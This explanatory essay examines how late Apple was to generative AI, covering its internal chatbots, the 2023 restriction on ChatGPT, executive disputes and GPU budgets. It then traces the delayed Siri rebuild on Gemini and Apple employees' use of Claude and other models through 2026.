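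Independent researchers tested Apple's server model for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026). The model scored noticeably lower than Apple had reported when each prompt included five worked examples, but between Apple's 2024 and 2025 figures when prompts gave no examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers attributed most of the discrepancy to differences in configuration and setup, so the test does not show that Apple exaggerated. The gap between the model's scores and those of its leading competitors was larger than the gap between its scores and Apple's reported figures.

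### The chatbot and the halted rollout

Apple's publications describe the tools and models it used for products, not the internal chatbot. Only unnamed insiders have described the chatbot's quality, number of users and conditions for access. The employees' description of it as a plain copy is believable because they had little reason to belittle their own company's work, but nobody has published a test or transcript. The OpenAI trial is no better supported. The code in iOS 17.4 shows that Apple later used OpenAI's technology for testing, but not that it ran a corporate trial in 2022 or 2023.

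9to5Mac interpreted the chatbot as Apple's answer to the privacy risks of outside AI tools. Bloomberg encouraged this reading by comparing Apple with Samsung and other companies that had built internal chatbots after worries about leaks. This reading probably explains why Apple extended access in 2023, but not why the chatbot existed, since a small team had made it as an experiment months earlier. The chatbot also required special approval, so it could not replace ChatGPT for everyone covered by the restriction.

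The halted rollout suggests that Apple's security concerns went beyond OpenAI and Microsoft. If Apple had worried only about other companies storing its data, a chatbot it controlled would have solved the problem. Bloomberg did not explain the concerns, but several are plausible for a company as secretive as Apple. A chatbot trained on internal documents could reveal an unreleased product to an employee on another project, and one that recorded questions would collect secrets in one place. The chatbot may also have run on Google Cloud, as Ajax did, in which case employees' questions would still have gone to another company's servers.

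Fear of leaks cannot explain why Apple barred the chatbot's output from customer features, since the risk of leaks came from what employees typed in. Apple may have worried about errors, or about copyrighted code the model had memorised. Either way, it was cautious about generative AI itself as well as the companies that sold it.

Apple was nevertheless willing to use OpenAI's technology under conditions it controlled. If Bloomberg's sources were right about the trial, Apple was testing that technology around the time it added ChatGPT to its list of restricted software. By January 2024, Apple's test code was sending requests directly to OpenAI. In a company trial, Apple could choose the data and negotiate the terms, which it couldn't do when an engineer used a personal ChatGPT account.

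## How late Apple was: later accounts, products and staff tools

When Bloomberg reported on Apple GPT in July 2023, ChatGPT had been available for almost eight months and Apple still had no clear plan to offer generative AI to its customers. Together with the restriction, this made Apple look as if it had started late. Later insider accounts, Apple's products and the tools its staff use make it possible to check that impression.

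### Cook, Giannandrea and Federighi in 2023

Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive at the time, publicly argued for going slowly. In May 2023 he told investors that the technology had a "number of issues that need to be sorted" and that Apple would add AI to its products on a "very thoughtful basis", according to the Bloomberg story that IBJ reprinted. He said Apple already used AI to detect car crashes and falls. He also told Good Morning America that he used ChatGPT, which Apple had restricted some employees from using at work. In September he confirmed that Apple was "of course" working on generative AI but did not say what it was making, according to AppleInsider's *Apple plans more AI in iOS, improved Siri in $1B technology push*.

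Bloomberg's sources, however, said Apple had grown worried that generative AI might change how people use phones and computers. Its devices had brought in nearly $320 billion in the previous financial year. Giannandrea and Federighi led the response together but disagreed. Giannandrea wanted to wait and see how other companies' products developed. Bloomberg did not state Federighi's position, but the disagreement implies that he wanted to move faster.

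### Insiders' accounts of the delay

In October 2023 Gurman wrote that ChatGPT's success had surprised Apple's executives, who had been "scrambling since late last year" to catch up. In his newsletter, as quoted by BGR, a single unnamed person with knowledge of the matter called it "a pretty big miss internally".

Federighi "became a convert" to generative AI after trying GitHub Copilot over Christmas 2022, according to iMore's *Microsoft Copilot impressed Apple's software chief so much he went all in*, which summarizes a June 2024 Wall Street Journal story. iMore and MacRumors' summary, *Apple's Push Into AI Allegedly Happened After Craig Federighi Tried Microsoft AI* (2024), both report that he then asked his engineers to find ways to put the technology into Apple's software. Within five months Apple was advising employees not to use Copilot. These facts are compatible, since Federighi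 may have tried Copilot on code unrelated to Apple, but neither article explains what he used it for.

The Journal also reported that Federighi's software group had earlier found Giannandrea's AI group so hard to work with that it built its own image and video recognition tools, and that Giannandrea's group had been short of computing power, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple went all in on AI after Craig Federighi tested Github Copilot*.

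The New York Times detailed that shortage in April 2025. Early in 2023 Giannandrea asked for more GPUs, the chips that most companies use to train large models. Apple's data centres had about 50,000, which were more than five years old, while Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were buying hundreds of thousands. Cook approved a plan to double the team's chip budget, but the finance chief, Luca Maestri, cut the increase to less than half that, according to passages quoted in 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook approved big AI investment in 2023*. The team then had to negotiate with Google and Amazon for computing power.

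Laptop Mag's *Inside Apple’s AI struggles* reported that Maestri had reduced the budget itself to less than half, whereas the Times reported that it still grew, by less than 50%. The Times relied on five people familiar with the process, according to heise online's *Apple's CFO allegedly blocked the procurement of GPUs*. An Apple spokeswoman replied that the company had fulfilled Giannandrea's request over time. The Times' account and Apple's can both be true, because chips that arrived in 2024 could not have helped in 2023. But the cut cannot be the only reason Apple relied on Google's computers, because its engineers had moved to Google's JAX library before Maestri made his decision.

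Gurman and Bennett (2025), in *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, traced the delay back much further. According to iClarified's *Why Apple Still Can't Catch Up in AI* (2025), some senior software executives wanted a bigger role for AI in the mid-2010s, but Federighi was unconvinced. After Giannandrea arrived in 2018, Federighi remained reluctant to spend heavily on AI because he did not want to take resources from Apple's yearly operating system updates. Giannandrea argued that consumers distrusted tools like ChatGPT and often wanted to turn them off.

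These accounts are consistent if the two men were cautious about different things. Federighi resisted large investments in AI until ChatGPT and Copilot changed his mind. Giannandrea wanted the investment but doubted that people wanted chatbots, which would explain why he asked for thousands of chips in the same year that he advised waiting.

It is harder to say who was to blame. Bloomberg's *Did Apple Sleep Through the AI Revolution?* (2025) reports that Gurman interviewed several employees and people close to Apple, some anonymously, and that Apple declined to comment. By then the failure was public and colleagues had reason to blame one another. Some complained that Giannandrea's engineers had received vouchers for free lunches, which Apple does not normally provide. Giannandrea blamed the marketing teams for promoting unfinished features. Gurman also wrote or co-wrote the July 2023, October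 2023 and May 2025 stories, so they do not independently confirm one another. The Journal and the Times are a better check on his reporting, and both reported that the AI group lacked computing power.

### From Apple Intelligence to Siri AI

Apple's release dates do not depend on anonymous sources.

| Date | Apple's step | Time since ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Announced Apple Intelligence, a link to ChatGPT and a more personal Siri | 18 months |
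| October 2024 | Released the first Apple Intelligence features | 23 months |
| January 2026 | Announced an agreement to use Google's Gemini | More than 3 years |
| Late 2026 | Released the new Siri in beta | Almost 4 years |

The ChatGPT link lets Siri pass complex requests to OpenAI's model. Apple asks the user's permission before sending anything and hides the user's IP address from OpenAI. Giannandrea, Apple's head of AI, had wanted to use Gemini instead because of privacy concerns about OpenAI, but Apple's corporate development team overruled him, according to a summary of Gurman and Bennett's article.

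The new Siri was supposed to answer questions using a user's own messages, calendar and files. Apple advertised it in 2024 with a television commercial in which Siri gives the name of someone the actor Bella Ramsey once met. Apple later withdrew the commercial because the feature had not arrived. It had aimed to release the feature in April 2025. Weeks before that, Federighi tried a test version on his own phone and found that many of the advertised features did not work. According to Gurman and Bennett, Apple had kept Siri's old code for tasks such as setting alarms and added new code for requests involving personal data. The parts often worked separately but failed when engineers combined them.

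Federighi has confirmed the outline. According to Fast Company Middle East, he told TechRadar that Siri produced too many unreliable results in testing and that the team decided it needed a second version of the architecture. Giannandrea lost control of the project, and in December 2025 Apple announced that he was stepping down. Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025) called Apple's entry into generative AI "fumbled".

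Apple considered several suppliers for the rebuilt Siri. Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with the price doubling each year for three years, according to Cult of Mac's *Apple almost rebuilt Siri around Claude*. Google's price was reportedly about $1 billion a year. Both figures are insiders' estimates, and the companies have not published the contract. The Information, citing a person with direct knowledge, reported that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres and can use it to make smaller models for particular tasks or devices. Federighi has said that Siri does not run on Gemini itself and that Apple used Gemini's outputs to refine its own models.

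The result, called Siri AI, was still in beta in late 2026, more than two years after Apple first announced the more personal Siri. Apple plans to limit how much each customer can use it and other features that depend on its servers.

### What Apple's staff may use

Apple GPT's successors included Veritas, a chatbot that Apple's employees used to test new Siri features, Bloomberg reported in September 2025. Unlike Apple GPT, Veritas contributed to a product for customers. Oreskovic (2025) reports in *Apple finally has an AI chatbot, but you can't use it* that Apple did not plan to release Veritas, which Bloomberg's Mark Gurman considered a mistake because Siri's reputation might put people off good technology.

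Enchanté, which Apple gave its employees in November 2025, is much closer to a replacement for ChatGPT. Employees use it for software development, proofreading, general questions and file analysis. It offers Claude and Gemini alongside Apple's own models and runs on the employee's computer or on private servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Employees Using 'Enchanté' Internal AI Chatbot to Speed Up Work*, which summarised a Macworld report. This setup removes most of the ways data could leak through ChatGPT in 2023. Enchanté is also much more widely used than Apple GPT, which required special approval. 9to5Mac's *Report details the AI chatbots Apple uses to boost employee productivity* mentions an internal memo that allows employees to use Enchanté for everyday work, and lists engineering, design, marketing and leadership among its users.

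Gurman went further in January 2026, telling the technology talk show TBPN that "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point." He said Apple had custom versions of Claude on its own servers and used them for product development and internal tools. Christoffel quoted the interview in *Apple ‘runs on Anthropic,’ says Mark Gurman*. Macworld also reported that Apple runs Claude on private servers.

Better evidence that Apple's developers use Claude emerged in spring 2026, when someone noticed that Apple had mistakenly included files named Claude.md in version 5.13 of the Apple Support app. Developers write these files to give Claude instructions about a software project. Apple quickly released version 5.13.1 without them. The blog post *Claude at Apple* (2026) concluded that the files probably related to building the app and not to answering customers' questions. They don't show whose servers Claude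 was running on. They were also a small leak of Apple's internal material through its own release process, not through an AI provider.

Apple has encouraged outside developers to work the same way. In February 2026 it added Anthropic's Claude Agent and OpenAI's Codex to Xcode, its software for writing apps (*Xcode 26.3 unlocks the power of agentic coding*, 2026). Both are agents, which can carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Three years earlier, Apple had advised its staff against using a tool that completed lines of code.

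By late 2026 Apple was rationing AI by cost. In October it lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200, and it was considering $100 for some teams, according to Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). An engineer who spent $200 every working day would cost Apple about $50,000 a year. Some employees said they had rarely reached the old limit, according to Kitson (2026), in *Apple cuts AI budgets for engineers to rein in rising costs*. Kitson also reported that:

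- Employees have access to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude.
- Non-technical staff have $100 a day, which could fall to $25 for some groups.
- Anyone who needs more must ask senior management.
- Apple encourages staff to choose cheaper models or ones that run on local hardware.

Reports of the budgets rely on unnamed people, as reports of the restriction did in 2023. Kobie (2026), in *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*, referred to "multiple reports", but the two she cited were Bloomberg's and a TechCrunch article that repeated it. Reuters' *Apple cuts employee AI budgets in cost-control push, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) also credited Bloomberg. Apple did not respond to Kobie. *Claude at Apple* offers weak earlier support. Six months before Bloomberg's story, it reproduced a social media post from someone who said a friend at Apple had more than $200 a day to spend on Claude.

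None of these sources gives a date for a formal change to the 2023 restriction. Apple may have withdrawn it or added exceptions until it hardly mattered, or it may still apply to personal accounts. A version of Claude on Apple's own servers does not count as an outside AI tool under the restriction, so Apple could have introduced Enchanté without changing the rule. It is less clear whether allowing ChatGPT required a change, because the reports on the budgets do not explain where it runs or on what terms. The dates support only the conclusion that many employees had approved access to outside companies' models by November 2025.

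### Testing the case for a late start

The argument based on the 2023 reports is that Apple kept its staff from using the best tools, could build only a copy of ChatGPT, and had nothing planned for customers.

The restriction adds little to the evidence that Apple was late. Amazon and Samsung also limited employees' use of ChatGPT while developing their own AI, and a company far ahead of OpenAI would have had just as much reason to protect its code. At most, the restriction may have made Apple's late start worse. If a few days with Copilot could change Federighi's mind, other Apple employees might have learned something from using it too. But no insider is known to have blamed the restriction for the delay.

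The imitative chatbot is better evidence of how late Apple was, but it was a small team's experiment and didn't show the best Apple could do. Apple had started research on language models years before ChatGPT but had put little into it. The team was still small in 2023, when Giannandrea had to ask for modern chips.

The missing product plan matters most, and later events support this. Apple shipped its first generative AI features almost two years after ChatGPT's release. It was probably forming a plan by July 2023, but that was too late for the new Siri to be working when Apple started advertising it.

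### Was waiting a mistake?

Some defenders of Apple accept that it was late but deny that this did much harm. Brotman and Sack (2025), in *Don’t count out Apple in the ‘AI race’*, acknowledged the scepticism about Apple's apparent inertia but argued that the company might be in the best position of all. Gurman reported that Cook made a similar case to employees in August 2025, noting that Apple is typically late to promising technologies. The iPhone was not the first smartphone, and the iPad was not the first tablet. Apple also had more than two billion devices in use, so a chatbot that invented answers could have done more damage to Apple than to a start-up.

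Siegler and John Voorhees, two writers who follow Apple closely, doubt that the precedent applies to AI. In *There's No Free Lunch at Apple*, Siegler argued that AI improves through rapid iteration, while Apple prefers to release polished products slowly, and that good AI products may require a company to work on the underlying technology itself. Voorhees, responding to *Why Apple Still Hasn’t Cracked AI*, argued that Apple can enter a hardware market late because it is good at design and managing suppliers, but that these strengths don't help much with models that change faster than its yearly software releases.

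The delayed Siri supports the critics of Apple's waiting. After waiting, Apple hurried and advertised features that did not work, which a company holding back until its technology was ready would not have done. Customers sued it for false advertising.

Licensing has turned out better. If the reported price is right, Gemini costs Apple about 1% of its operating expenses, which were $75.5 billion in its 2026 financial year. Apple got that price after rejecting a much higher one from Anthropic, so the strategy depends on having several good suppliers to choose from. Apple had them in January 2026 but would have had far less choice in early 2023, which is a point in favour of having waited to sign a large contract.

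Gurman argued against licensing on Bloomberg's podcast. He said that Apple's best products depended on technology it owned, such as the iPhone's touchscreen and Apple's own processors, and that future products such as augmented-reality glasses and robots will depend on AI in the same way. Apple's access to Gemini weakens this objection somewhat, because Apple can use the model to make smaller ones that run on its own devices. But Apple would still rely on Google for the next large model, and it has not yet released such glasses or robots.
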